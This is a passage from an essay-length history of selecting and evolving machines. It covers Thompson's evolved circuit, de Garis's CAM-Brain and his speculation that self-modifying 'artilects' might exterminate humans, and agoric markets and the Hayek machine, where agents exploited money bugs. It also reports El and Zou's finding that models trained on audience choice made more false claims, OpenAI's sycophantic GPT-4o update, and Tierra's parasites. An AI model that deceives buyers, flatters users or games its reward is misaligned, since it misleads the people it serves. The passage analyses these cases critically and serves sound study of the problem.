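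The chip's temperature had varied over a range of about ten degrees Celsius during the run. The circuit worked perfectly across that range, but its output began to flicker outside it. Thompson tested this by heating the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. He also loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip. The best string lost about 7 per cent of its score there, but another member of the population was almost perfect, and a hundred more generations restored full performance.

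As a remedy, he proposed scoring each string on about ten chips from different batches, some hot and some cold, with different supply voltages, so that only robust circuits would do well. He admitted that this might fail, because no set of tests covers every combination of conditions.

Anyone breeding a machine for its character would face the same difficulty. An engineer who had written a care robot's program by hand could read the code to find out why it brings a thirsty man water. If the program had evolved the way Thompson's circuit did, the engineer would have to rely on more tests, or on a long investigation that might end with only a list of possible causes. Thompson's circuit was this hard to explain even though it used only 32 cells and only had to tell two tones apart.

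### Growing neurons in a grid

De Garis had begun with small neural networks, webs of simple units that pass signals to one another and are loosely modelled on nerve cells. For his doctoral thesis he evolved networks to control LIZZY, a simulated four-legged creature. One network made it walk straight, and others made it turn, peck at food or mate. Almost every network he tried to evolve worked, but each one he added made the creature move more slowly on his Macintosh's screen, so he decided he needed special hardware. ATR's CAM-Brain project began in 1993, and its goal was an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001.

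In his progress report *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), de Garis based his case on what he called the "complexity independence" of evolutionary methods. A genetic algorithm uses only the candidates' scores, so their internal complexity doesn't matter as long as the scores keep rising. Engineers could therefore build systems too complex for them to design. He conceded that the products "tend to be black boxes" and that this might not be good science, but he thought there might be no other way to build systems with trillions of components.

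The networks grew inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states by a fixed rule based on their neighbours' states. (CAM stands for cellular automata machine.) In the first version, growth signals travelled along a trail of cells and made its end extend, turn or fork. Two trails that collided could form a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Only the sequence of growth signals evolved; de Garis wrote the rules by hand. He wrote 11,000 for a flat grid and expected to need about 150,000 for a three-dimensional one.

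The team later simplified the scheme so that it would fit on chips. de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, describe a module as a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells with room for up to 1,152 neurons. A run of the genetic algorithm works like this:

1. Give every cell a six-bit growth instruction, such as "grow straight", "turn left" or "split into three", and place some neurons in the cube.
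2. Let each neuron send out growth signals. A blank cell that receives one becomes part of a dendrite, which collects signals for the neuron, or of an axon, which carries the neuron's output away. It then passes the growth signal on in the direction that its instruction gives.
3. When growth is complete, feed in test signals, which are strings of ones and zeros. A neuron adds up what reaches it and fires if the total exceeds a threshold.
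4. Compare the module's output with the target output that a human engineer has specified. A closer match earns a higher score.
5. Cross and mutate the instructions of the best modules, and start again.

The search may grow and test 60,000 modules to get one good one, with up to 100 modules in a population and up to 600 generations. A special-purpose machine from MIT took up to 69 minutes to do this. The CAM-Brain Machine, which Michael Korkin's company Genobyte built in Boulder, Colorado, was meant to do it in about a second. It contained 72 FPGAs from the same family as Thompson's and could update about 150 billion cells a second. Its memory had space for 32,768 modules, or nearly 40 million neurons.

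### Readable bits, unreadable circuits

Thompson had let his circuit exploit the physics of the chip. De Garis and Korkin used their chips to simulate a digital model very quickly, so stray electrical effects could not contribute to how a module worked. Every cell had a definite state that anyone could read out. If physics had been the only reason Thompson's Sussex circuit was hard to understand, the Kyoto modules should have been easy to understand.

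While waiting for the machine, de Garis and his colleagues evolved some sample modules in software. One was a timer, which put out zeros for 30 ticks, ones for 20 and then zeros for 20 more. Another computed "one or the other but not both" and scored 240 points out of 256. The team considered a detector of moving lines its most significant result, and named it after Hubel and Wiesel, who won a Nobel Prize for finding cells in the cat's brain that fire when lines at a particular angle move at a particular speed. The module's output contained many more ones when a horizontal line moved down a grid of 12 by 12 inputs than when 12 random inputs fired at each tick. The team had "no idea" how it did this. They called the method "superior engineering, but inferior science", and thought its ability to outdo human designers made up for the inferior science.

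The name "line motion detector" describes what the engineers hoped to get, but the module may not respond specifically to line motion. One test signal was a moving line that repeated regularly and the other was noise, so a module that responded to any regular pattern would have scored just as well. Testing it with a line moving upwards or sideways would have helped to settle this, but the reported test didn't include one. If someone had designed the circuit, its diagram would show what the module responds to. Because this circuit was evolved, only more tests could show whether it works as the engineers hoped.

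### A second to evolve, half an hour to specify

This is a very pure form of directed selection. Human "evolutionary engineers" would choose each module's function, test signals and target output, and human "brain architects" would then decide by hand how to connect the modules. In an email of February 2000, de Garis insisted that brain building would "certainly NOT be random", although what happened inside each module was random. Any cooperation among the modules would come from the architects who wired them together. Since whole brains didn't compete with one another, selection could not shape a brain's character.

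de Garis and colleagues estimated that specifying a module would take half an hour of human thought. Four engineers would need two years to specify 32,000 of them, while the machine, at one second each, could evolve them all in about nine hours. The slow part of the work is therefore deciding what to ask for. The half hour includes no time for finding out how the result works, and the team didn't mean to find out. They expected that only "a few die-hard analysts" would ever want to know. Suppose such an analyst needed one working day per module. A full brain would take them about 130 years, and they would still have to work out how the modules affected each other.

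### The robot kitten

The first full brain was to control Robokoneko, a robot kitten whose name is Japanese for "robot, child, cat". It was designed to be about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors and a camera. The brain was far too big to fit inside, so it would control the kitten by radio. Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* reported a plan to update the whole brain 300 times a second. The team said it had chosen a kitten partly because a cute robot would attract media attention, which would help with funding after 2001.

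The kitten still existed only in simulation, according to *Building Artificial Brains* (McLennan, 1999), a survey written by a student for a course by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The team could not test tens of thousands of candidates on a real robot, and the detailed simulation ran too slowly, so it evolved the kitten's movements in a crude model made of blocks and set the starting values by hand to save time. It evolved modules for walking, veering left, bowing, stretching, arching the back and swimming the breaststroke. Each module would later need further tuning in the detailed simulation and again in a real robot.

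In November 1996 de Garis was still promising a billion neurons. Broderick (1996), in *de Garis brain project*, relayed a statement from his website that the group already had 10 million and expected to reach the target on time. By December 1998 the expected maximum was 40 million, though the billion was "still reachable if we really want". In September 1999 Slashdot's *CAM-Brain* quoted the project's revised figure of at most 75 million neurons in 64,000 modules. *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself* reports that the 2001 edition of the Guinness book of records listed the machine as the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain", with 74.5 million neurons. Korkin was then demonstrating the kitten as a figure walking on his laptop screen.

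These totals are maximum capacities. In his email of February 2000, de Garis wrote that the machine had only just started working and that he had no experience yet of combining many modules.

### About a month of running time

He moved that month to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought a CAM-Brain Machine for half a million dollars. *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) gives his account of what followed. The machine arrived in the summer of 2000, in an old building with poor air conditioning, and switching it on often cut the power. It worked properly after a move to a larger building, but by then the head of Starlab had fallen out with the machine's designer and hadn't paid him in full. The designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in the middle of 2001.

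De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month. He wrote that it did evolve modules in a few seconds, which he called "breath taking". His account is bitter about both of the other men, who might tell the story differently. But he had every reason to mention a working brain if there had been one, and he mentions only modules. The project therefore showed that a genetic algorithm can quickly produce small networks to order, but it never got far enough to show whether thousands of them together would form anything like a mind.

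De Garis himself came to doubt that real AI could be built yet. In the profile *Hugo de Garis*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, he says it will probably have to wait until scientists can scan the brain, because "our present tools are too primitive". By 2002 he had turned to quantum computing, which he predicted would largely replace evolutionary methods.

### Reception among the transhumanists

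Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, had posted this account to Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry humans beyond their biological limits. List members had followed the project for years, at first with some excitement. In January, Leitl (1997) forwarded the news, in *"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*, that construction would go ahead and that the machine was due that summer. That December, in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, Broderick (1997) recalled a "flurry" on the list about a year before and checked the website again to see whether de Garis was keeping to his schedule.

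By 2002 the tone was drier. "Is he a dud?" Broderick asked about de Garis, and answered that no, he was now an associate professor in Utah. Broderick also complained about "that damned receding Spike", using his own name for a future point at which technological change runs out of control. He and Leitl treated de Garis mainly as someone who might deliver an important machine, and they relayed neuron counts and delivery dates. De Garis had meanwhile been warning for over a decade that such machines could end humanity.

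### Why he expected no guarantee of friendliness

De Garis's warnings predate the project. He wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) in May 1989, using the word "artilect" for an artificial intellect that might far surpass ours. He accepted that engineers would build fairly intelligent, completely obedient machines, but he worried about a machine clever enough to redesign itself by trial and error, which he called the "Darwinian artilect".

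Such a machine would experiment on its own structure and keep whatever worked. It needs a standard to decide what works, and that standard is also part of its structure. At the top there must be some "givens" that nothing higher can judge. If the artilect changes those, it has no way to tell whether the change is an improvement, except perhaps biology's test of whether the result survives. De Garis thought artilects might have no alternative to that test. The experiments would be partly random, and humans couldn't foresee the consequences, because that would take a greater intellect than ours. The artilects' "moral circuits" might change along with everything else. They might then lose their sympathy for us and, in a shortage of materials, decide to remove the inferior species that consumes the most, just as, he pointed out, people have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle.

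He therefore saw no point in giving an artilect a moral code at the start. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics might suit a machine that stays as its makers built it, but an artilect's random changes could alter the laws too. In a later passage, reproduced in a forum thread called *Are you a Cosmist or a Terran?*, he also dismissed Asimov's idea as naive because a brain made of so many evolved circuits would contain too many unforeseen interactions for anyone to predict its behaviour. This argument applies even to a brain that never modifies itself. It fits his team's experience with single modules, but he was extrapolating, since he had hardly begun to join modules together.

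Moravec expected his Exes to leave their fundamental principles alone because the effects of changing them were so hard to foresee. De Garis started from much the same premise but inferred that artilects would experiment anyway and could lose their decency by accident.

The disagreement is about whether cautious artilects would survive competition with bolder ones. An artilect that never changes its fundamentals avoids fatal mistakes, but it also gives up any improvements it might have found there, and de Garis thought that limiting experiments would lead to stagnation. The cautious ones would outlast the rest if nearly all such changes were fatal, but if bold rivals gained a lot from them, the cautious ones would fall behind, and in Moravec's pond the fast eat the slow. Neither man had evidence about which would happen.

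De Garis's argument shows that nobody could guarantee an artilect's goodwill, but not that hostility is likely. He usually worded his conclusion carefully, writing that hostilities "cannot be excluded". The comparison with mosquitoes suggests something worse, but it is only a comparison, and people also make an effort to protect animals that are of no use to them.

Still, neither de Garis's views nor his experiments support the idea that selection makes machines benevolent. He believed that evolution was the way to build artificial brains and spent about a decade on it, but he didn't expect it to guarantee kindness. His experiments rewarded modules for matching a target signal, not for how they treated anyone. The solutions he considered were meant to keep artilects away from people. One was a worldwide ban, enforced by at least a skeleton world government. The other was to ship the scientists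 who wanted artilects to a distant planet and let them "suffer the consequences" there. He added that even this might be too risky, because the artilects could come back.

### Why he built them anyway

de Garis expected humanity to split over the question. He gave the name "Cosmists" to those who would let artilects evolve freely, and "Terras" to those who would stop them. The conflict, he thought, would become military and would span the planet. It gave him the title of his book *The Artilect War* (2001), in which the Terras had become "Terrans". He was still predicting the split years later, when de Garis used the same title for a conference paper. Part of the danger he foresaw was therefore that humans would kill each other over whether to build artilects at all.

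De Garis sympathized with both camps. The 1990 article raises the possibility that humanity has a moral duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and that holding back would be a "crime" on a cosmic scale. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he wrote that he would love to go down in history as the "father of the artificial brain", but not as the "father of gigadeaths" (billions of deaths). He said a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work, but he spoke up so that people could stop artilects from appearing if they chose to.

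De Garis didn't think they should stop yet. He argued that for the next thirty years or so, artificial brains would be far too useful to suppress, since they would clean houses and teach children. His team had forecast an industry that might be worth a trillion euros a year within twenty years. But thirty years of use would also make stopping harder, because households, companies and armies would come to depend on the machines. De Garis had seen part of this problem in 1990, when he wrote that a world state able to enforce a ban was unlikely to exist in time, and that military and political pressure might keep the research going "until it is too late". His case for continuing to build artificial brains relied on people being able to stop later, which he had already given them good reason to doubt.

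## Markets of programs: Miller and Drexler's argument that trade rewards service

De Garis saw no way to guarantee that an artilect would treat people well, and Moravec relied on taxes and built-in law to keep his robot companies under control. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler thought that a market with the right ground rules could itself do more to secure good behaviour. Miller was a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Drexler, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was already known for his writing on nanotechnology. In 1988 they published three papers on "agoric" systems (from the Greek *agora*, a marketplace), in which programs would own resources, charge one another for services and survive by earning.

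Miller and Drexler wanted to get useful work out of computer systems too complicated for anyone to plan. They didn't claim that the programs would care about anybody, but they explained in some detail why selection in a market might favour programs that serve others over programs that plunder them. Anyone who hopes that trade will make machines decent needs an explanation of that kind.

### Programs that pay rent

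An operating system normally decides by fixed rules which program gets memory and processor time. *Markets and Computation*, one of the three papers, compares this to central planning. Miller and Drexler expected this approach to become grossly inefficient on large networks, because knowledge of which jobs matter most is scattered among thousands of programmers. They proposed that storage space and processor time have owners who charge for them. A translation program, for example, would pay rent for its memory, pay a dictionary program for each word it looked up, add a margin and bill the user. If users didn't pay enough to cover its costs, it would run out of money and stop.

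In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) also describe a "direct market" in which a successful program can expand by keeping its earnings, buying more processing power with them and making slightly altered copies of itself. Such programs would meet Lewontin's conditions for selection. In human markets, by contrast, a clever business method can't own anything, and the money it makes goes to the people who use it. Miller and Drexler concede that a direct market looks more like "social darwinism" than human society does, but they see no harm in it because programs aren't hurt when they go broke. That assumption was safe for the software of 1988, but it would need re-examining if the programs were minds.

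### Teeth and armour

*Comparative Ecology* compares the strategies that are evolutionarily stable under the rules of nature with those that are stable under the rules of a market. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare newcomers can't displace it once nearly everyone follows it.

Miller and Drexler summed up the stable strategy in nature as "teeth and armor". Animals have to eat, and their prey gain nothing from being eaten, so each side evolves to defeat the other. Cheetahs get faster, and so do gazelles. Plants also waste energy by growing huge wooden trunks to take their neighbours' light. If they cooperated, they could cover the Earth in something like grass or moss and store the energy as sugar or oil.

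In Miller and Drexler's idealised market, no program can take anything by force, because software can make theft impossible, whereas human law can only punish it. Encapsulation, a standard programming technique, prevents one program from reading or altering the contents of another, and cryptography prevents programs from forging money and trademarks.

Under that rule, a program that needs something it can't make must get it from an owner who agrees to give it up. It can't count on gifts, because programs that give their goods away do worse in competition than those that don't. It therefore has to offer something the owner values more. Sellers look for buyers because both sides gain from a sale, whereas a gazelle gains nothing by attracting a cheetah. Even rivals in the same trade compete by trying to serve customers better.

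Sellers can still lie, and Miller and Drexler expected cheats to do well in a new market full of trusting buyers. Suspicious buyers would then outcompete the trusting ones, and the cheats would run out of victims. The stable strategy would be "productive and wary", honest when selling and careful when buying. They proposed testing this hypothesis by running such a market and letting outsiders enter programs.

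Miller and Drexler also described the profit motive as an instruction to do what people will pay for, "but cheat customers, if your reputation won't catch up with you". They added that selection produces this behaviour regardless of what anyone feels. A selfless boss could do exactly what profit requires, if only to stay in a position to do good later. Likewise, if two care robots give identical service but only one cares about its patients, they earn the same and leave the same number of copies. Trade can therefore spread cooperation without making benevolence more common.

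### Four premises

Even the claim about cooperation depends on secure property, buyers who know what they are getting, money that ultimately comes from people, and rules that no program can change.

Property rights in a computational market protect only those who hold them. Encapsulation stops a spelling program from overwriting its rivals' bank balances instead of earning money by spelling. But it doesn't protect hospital patients if a route-planning program saves a delivery firm money by sending lorries past the hospital all night. That program has stolen nothing from other programs, and its customer is satisfied. Miller and Drexler thought that computational markets could largely avoid such side effects, because using memory or processor time doesn't pollute anything. They were right about those resources, but programs that direct lorries can still harm people outside the market.

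Buyers can judge some services much better than others. Anyone can see whether a program has sorted a list, but a tax program that invents deductions can look excellent until an audit three years later, and by then its maker may have sold thousands of copies. Miller and Drexler didn't think any official could police this kind of deception, since the official would have to understand every commitment between programs. They left the job to buyers and reputation agencies such as *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests products.

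People also have to keep paying if the market is to reward programs for serving them. Miller and Drexler described human users as the ultimate source of the market's money, and therefore of its standard of good performance. Suppose that people hold 1,000 units of money and spend 100 a year on software, while the programs spend their earnings only on each other. After ten years the people have nothing left, and the programs can keep trading without them. This doesn't happen as long as people own the computers and collect rent from the programs. If the programs bought the computers too, people would need another source of income, such as the taxes that supported Moravec's pensioners. Even if people keep paying, the market serves only those who have money.

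EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had already shown the need for fixed rules. It evolved rules of thumb that rated one another for "interestingness", and higher-rated rules got more computing time. One rule reached the maximum rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others found interesting. Lenat dealt with such parasites by tuning rules by hand and freezing some so the program couldn't modify them. Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that nobody can create. Unlike a rating, a payment leaves the giver with less, so programs that only pay each other can't get richer as a group. They run out of money buying processor time unless someone outside the group pays for what they produce.

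Their remedy fails if a program finds a way to mint money. Later in the paper, Miller and Drexler also loosened the rules, imagining that programs could choose among competing legal environments and that popular ones would spread. The programs' choices would then select the rules. If one environment made route planners compensate hospital patients for lost sleep, the planners could move to another that didn't. Miller and Drexler were wary of letting programs vote, since anyone could create vast numbers of useless programs to cast votes, but letting programs leave also gives them a good deal of influence. They suggested falling back on the simple market rules if more elaborate legal systems didn't work.

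### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum, of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, built a small economy of this sort and named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek. He described the first version in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996). *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version that learned to solve puzzles with coloured blocks. The blocks stand in four stacks, and the system must copy the first stack onto the second by moving one block at a time. It receives a reward only when it has completed the copy and declared that it is done.

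The machine is a population of short programs, called agents, each with its own money. They take turns as follows:

1. Every agent works out what it would do to the blocks and how much the result would be worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
2. The highest bidder buys the puzzle from its current owner and makes its moves.
3. It then sells the puzzle to the winner of the next auction, or collects the reward if it has finished.

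Suppose agent A pays 3 for an eight-block puzzle and puts some blocks in place. Agent B pays A 5 for the improved puzzle, finishes it and collects a reward of 8. A has made 2 and B has made 3. If A had misplaced the blocks, no agent would have offered 5 for the puzzle. A can therefore earn money from a reward it never collects, but only by making the puzzle worth more to the next agent. Rich agents produce mutated offspring and take a share of the offspring's profits. Agents that lose too much money disappear.

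Starting from random code, this process produced more than a thousand agents with a division of labour. A few removed wrong blocks, most added right ones, and some declared the job done. The best run solved almost 90 per cent of puzzles with a 200-block stack, using a function the researchers had supplied to count correctly placed blocks. The best rival method managed stacks of only eight blocks with the same function, while the Hayek machine managed about 50 without it.

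Baum and Durdanovic also deliberately broke the system's rules. Normally, an owner can keep the puzzle by outbidding everyone, which is free because it pays itself. In one set of runs, the highest bidder had only the best chance of winning, so the owner could lose the puzzle to a lower bid. These runs never got past six blocks. When agents could obtain money without earning it, in some cases because of a programming bug, they quickly exploited this and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. In another case, high taxes drained the system of money, and the economy collapsed. Baum and Durdanovic concluded that unless agents own everything of value and can't create money, they will profit by harming the system as a whole.

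This is good evidence for two of the four premises, secure property and fixed rules. It doesn't test the other two, because the Hayek machine had an ideal customer that rewarded only correct stacks. Agents couldn't earn the reward with a wrong stack that looked right, and their only other possible source of income was the researchers' mistakes.

Qi, Qu and colleagues revived the design with language models in *Economy of Minds* (2026). Their agents share one model but have different prompts, and each has a fixed bid and a bank balance. On a set of mathematics problems, agents that could write only about 128 tokens at a time began at 15.9 per cent correct and reached 57.0 per cent at best. The same model working alone without the limits scored 51.9 per cent. Here too, the reward came from the task, and no agent had to persuade a customer.

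### What audiences chose

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience that is easier to fool. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each item, a model wrote competing versions. The language model GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people, each with their own life story, who commented on the versions and picked one. The researchers then trained the model that wrote the versions on the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, that model also learned to predict the comments. Afterwards, the larger GPT-4o compared the writing with the source material and flagged false claims. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

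The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Setting | Model | Win rate against the original | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
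| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Qwen's social media posts are the clearest case. In a test on 1,024 articles, the number of posts with false claims rose from about 17 to about 49 after training. One trained model's post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78. In sales, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

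The sales figures are much weaker evidence than the paper's summary suggests. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise is roughly three or four more deceptive pitches out of 1,024, which is less than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model's pitches. Qwen's false sales claims also rose while its sales barely moved, so success with customers can't explain that increase. Llama's social media posts became more accurate. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with profiles of age, income and so on, misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but disinformation in elections didn't.

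The persuasion carried over to real people. When asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, they chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent).

The simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't look up what the watch case was made of, send it back or warn anyone, so the seller faced no penalty for inventing details. The experiment shows what buyers' choices can select for when the premise of informed buyers fails. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who can check claims and punish false ones, might keep a model more honest.

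OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said in May that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that the changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

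Users click thumbs-up just after reading an answer, before they have acted on it. Praise for a foolish business plan can get a good rating in seconds, months before the business fails. So although these users were real and free to complain, their ratings still recorded what pleased them at the time. OpenAI went back to the earlier version after people posted absurd examples in public, not in response to the ratings. In the terms used here, the company acted as a breeder. It could do so quickly because the flattery was blatant, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

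### Making honesty pay

A defender of markets can reply that all this is an argument for better markets, since whether cheating pays depends on what happens to sellers who cheat. Suppose a seller earns 2 from an honest job and 5 from a sham. A customer who catches the sham leaves, which costs the seller 20 in future profit. Cheating then pays if the chance of detection is below 3 in 20, or 15 per cent. If the customer writes a review and nine others like them leave too, the loss is 200 and the threshold drops to 1.5 per cent. With a fine of 40 and no review, the loss is 60 and the threshold is 5 per cent.

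Reviews, trademarks and fines already exist. Miller and Drexler valued reputation agencies because they make sellers answer to the whole community, even sellers who meet each customer only once. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou suggest that a false product claim, such as the invented silicone one, could violate it. AI companies can also refuse some kinds of work. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable block on training for sales or for attention on social media.

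This reply is partly right. The Hayek machine shows that changing the rules can have a large effect, and nothing in El and Zou's experiment suggests that deception would keep winning if it reliably lost customers. But reviews help people who are choosing a seller, and the patients kept awake by the lorries never chose the route planner. Liability can help them if a court will hear their case, but then the market only passes on the cost, and their protection comes from a law that people made and enforce, much as it does with Moravec's robot companies.

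Buyers may also find it easier to be wary. El and Zou suggest that people may leave their shopping to software agents, which would deal directly with sellers' agents. A buyer's agent could check every pitch against the product's specification, which few people do when buying a watch case. But a seller with access to the same agent could rehearse against it thousands of times before making a real offer, just as El and Zou's models practised on simulated customers.

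## Tierra: programs selected only for copying themselves

Programs in Miller and Drexler's markets survived by earning money from somebody. In Tierra, a system that the biologist Thomas Ray first ran in January 1990, programs only had to copy themselves to survive and didn't have to be useful to anyone. This makes Tierra the period's clearest case of natural selection in software.

Ray worked at the University of Delaware and had spent years studying vines in the rainforests of Costa Rica, where evolution was too slow to watch. Grow by Ginkgo (2021) traces his idea to an evening at Harvard, when a Go player from MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory told him that it was "trivial" to write a program that copies itself. About a decade later Ray bought a laptop and took his plan to the artificial-life group at Los Alamos. They thought it was hopeless because computer languages are brittle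 and random changes nearly always break a program. Ray knew that random changes to genes are usually disastrous too, and went ahead. He left the first run going overnight and came back to a memory full of programs he hadn't written.

### A soup of 60,000 instructions

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes getting round the brittleness by designing a virtual computer, one that exists only as software, with a small language of 32 instructions. In most machine languages, a program jumps to an exact numbered address, so a slight error sends it somewhere useless. A Tierran program searches for a pattern instead. If the digits 0001 follow a jump instruction, the program continues from the nearest place marked with the opposite digits, 1110. Ray borrowed this idea from the way molecules bind to each other when their shapes match.

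The memory, which he called the soup, had room for 60,000 instructions. Each program had sole permission to write in the block it occupied, but other programs could read and run the code there. A routine called the slicer gave every program short turns on the processor. A second routine, the reaper, began removing programs when the soup was about 80 per cent full. It generally removed the oldest first, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. The system introduced mutations by flipping a random bit for roughly every 10,000 instructions executed, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

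Ray wrote a single program by hand, the 80-instruction "ancestor". It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, allocates a free block of that size and copies itself there. The copy then becomes an independent program, and the ancestor starts again. On Ray's laptop, the ancestor and its descendants filled the soup with roughly 375 programs in about two minutes. After that, new programs could only use space that the reaper had cleared.

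Unlike a genetic algorithm, Tierra doesn't score programs, and the programs copy themselves. Ray still chose conditions that favoured some programs over others. When every program got turns of equal length, short programs had an advantage because they needed fewer turns to copy themselves. Ray could cancel or reverse that advantage by giving longer programs longer turns. In one run that favoured length, programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

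### Parasites, and programs that exploit them

A mutation changes an instruction without adding or removing any, but if it damages a marker, the program may measure itself wrongly and produce a shorter or longer copy. When conditions favoured short programs, these errors led to much faster copying. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

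Other programs got ahead by using their neighbours. These are the main kinds that Ray describes, with the length of an example of each:

| Program | Instructions | How it gets copied |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own code, which the 45-instruction parasite can't exploit for long |
| Second parasite | 51 | Survives alongside the resistant host |
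| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Runs its own code and takes over parasites' processor time |
| Social program | 61 | Needs a similar program just before it in memory |
| Cheater | 27 | Takes over processor time that passes between social programs |

A single flipped bit was enough to create the parasite. The ancestor marks the start of its copying code with 1100 and its own end with 1110. If the third digit of the first marker flips, the two markers match, and the program measures its length only up to the start of its copying code. It then copies only those 45 instructions, so its offspring have no copying code. They can't reproduce alone, but when one of them calls the missing code, the system searches nearby memory, usually within 200 to 400 instructions, and runs the first matching code it finds, even if that code belongs to another program.

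The parasite didn't damage its host directly, but it was shorter, so it competed better for space. It couldn't take over completely, because it needed hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had none within reach. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasite. When Ray put one parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. In other runs, a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could live among the resistant hosts. It differed from the first parasite only in that seven instructions had replaced one. Ray tried 14 other parasites of the same length against the same host, and all failed.

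The hyper-parasite exploited the parasites in turn. When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying code, the code didn't return control but went on to measure the hyper-parasite and put its location and length into the parasite's processor. From then on, the parasite spent its turns copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction.

Terms like "parasite" describe what a program's code does to other programs. None of these programs had a goal, and the system never rewarded exploitation as such. Programs that exploited their neighbours spread because doing so led to more copies, just as being short did.

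### Programs that copy only in groups

Once the hyper-parasites had eliminated the parasites, most of the remaining programs were closely related. Ray thought these were the right conditions for cooperation, and the 61-instruction social programs soon dominated.

After each copy, a program of this kind goes back to its beginning to measure itself again. The social program does this by searching for a marker that it has at the end of its code, and the search finds the same marker at the end of the program just before it in memory. The processor jumps there, then runs off the end of that neighbour and into the beginning of the original program. If there is no similar neighbour in that position, the jump fails and the program can't reproduce.

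Ray suggested that this dependence was an advantage because it allowed the programs to be shorter. They were 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor, partly because their markers had three digits instead of four. Three digits allow only eight different markers, and catching each other's jumps helped the programs work with so few.

This is cooperation in the sense used here, since each program's final instructions help its neighbour to reproduce. It evolved without a designer or any rule that rewarded helping, so it is fair evidence for the claim that selection can produce cooperation without human guidance.

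But the help reaches only a program that lies in the right place and jumps to the right marker. In a community of close relatives, that program almost always carries nearly the same code, so helping it spreads the code for helping. A program outside the group gets nothing and must now compete for space with programs a quarter shorter than the ancestor. The cheaters did benefit, because of their position. A cheater of 27 instructions sat between two social programs, caught the processor as it passed between them, and inserted its own location and length. The next program then made copies of the cheater.

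A program could also benefit others by accident. In one experiment, Ray switched off mutation and put 20 self-copying programs of different lengths together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds were left. When he repeated this with the 45-instruction parasite present, 15 of the 20 kinds remained after 35 million instructions. The parasite probably did most harm to whichever hosts were most common, which kept them from crowding out the rest. This helped the rarer hosts a lot, even though the parasite would have used their copying code too if it had come within reach.

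Selection didn't protect the population as a whole either. Two communities died out after programs of 700 to 1,400 instructions replaced programs of around 400. Ray thought the longer programs probably could no longer copy themselves accurately. At his mutation rates, a bit flips about once every 12 to 31 copies of the ancestor, but about once every one to three copies of a 1,000-instruction program.

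Ray considered it a strength of Tierra that the programs "invent their own fitness functions", by which he meant that they create the conditions under which other programs succeed or fail. He also quoted a warning from Peter Cariani, who thought robots that develop their own standards of performance wouldn't be useful for human purposes, because their standards might well diverge from ours. Nothing in Tierra made the programs' standards match ours. Only copying counted, so the programs got better at copying and at whatever helped it.

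### A nature reserve on the internet

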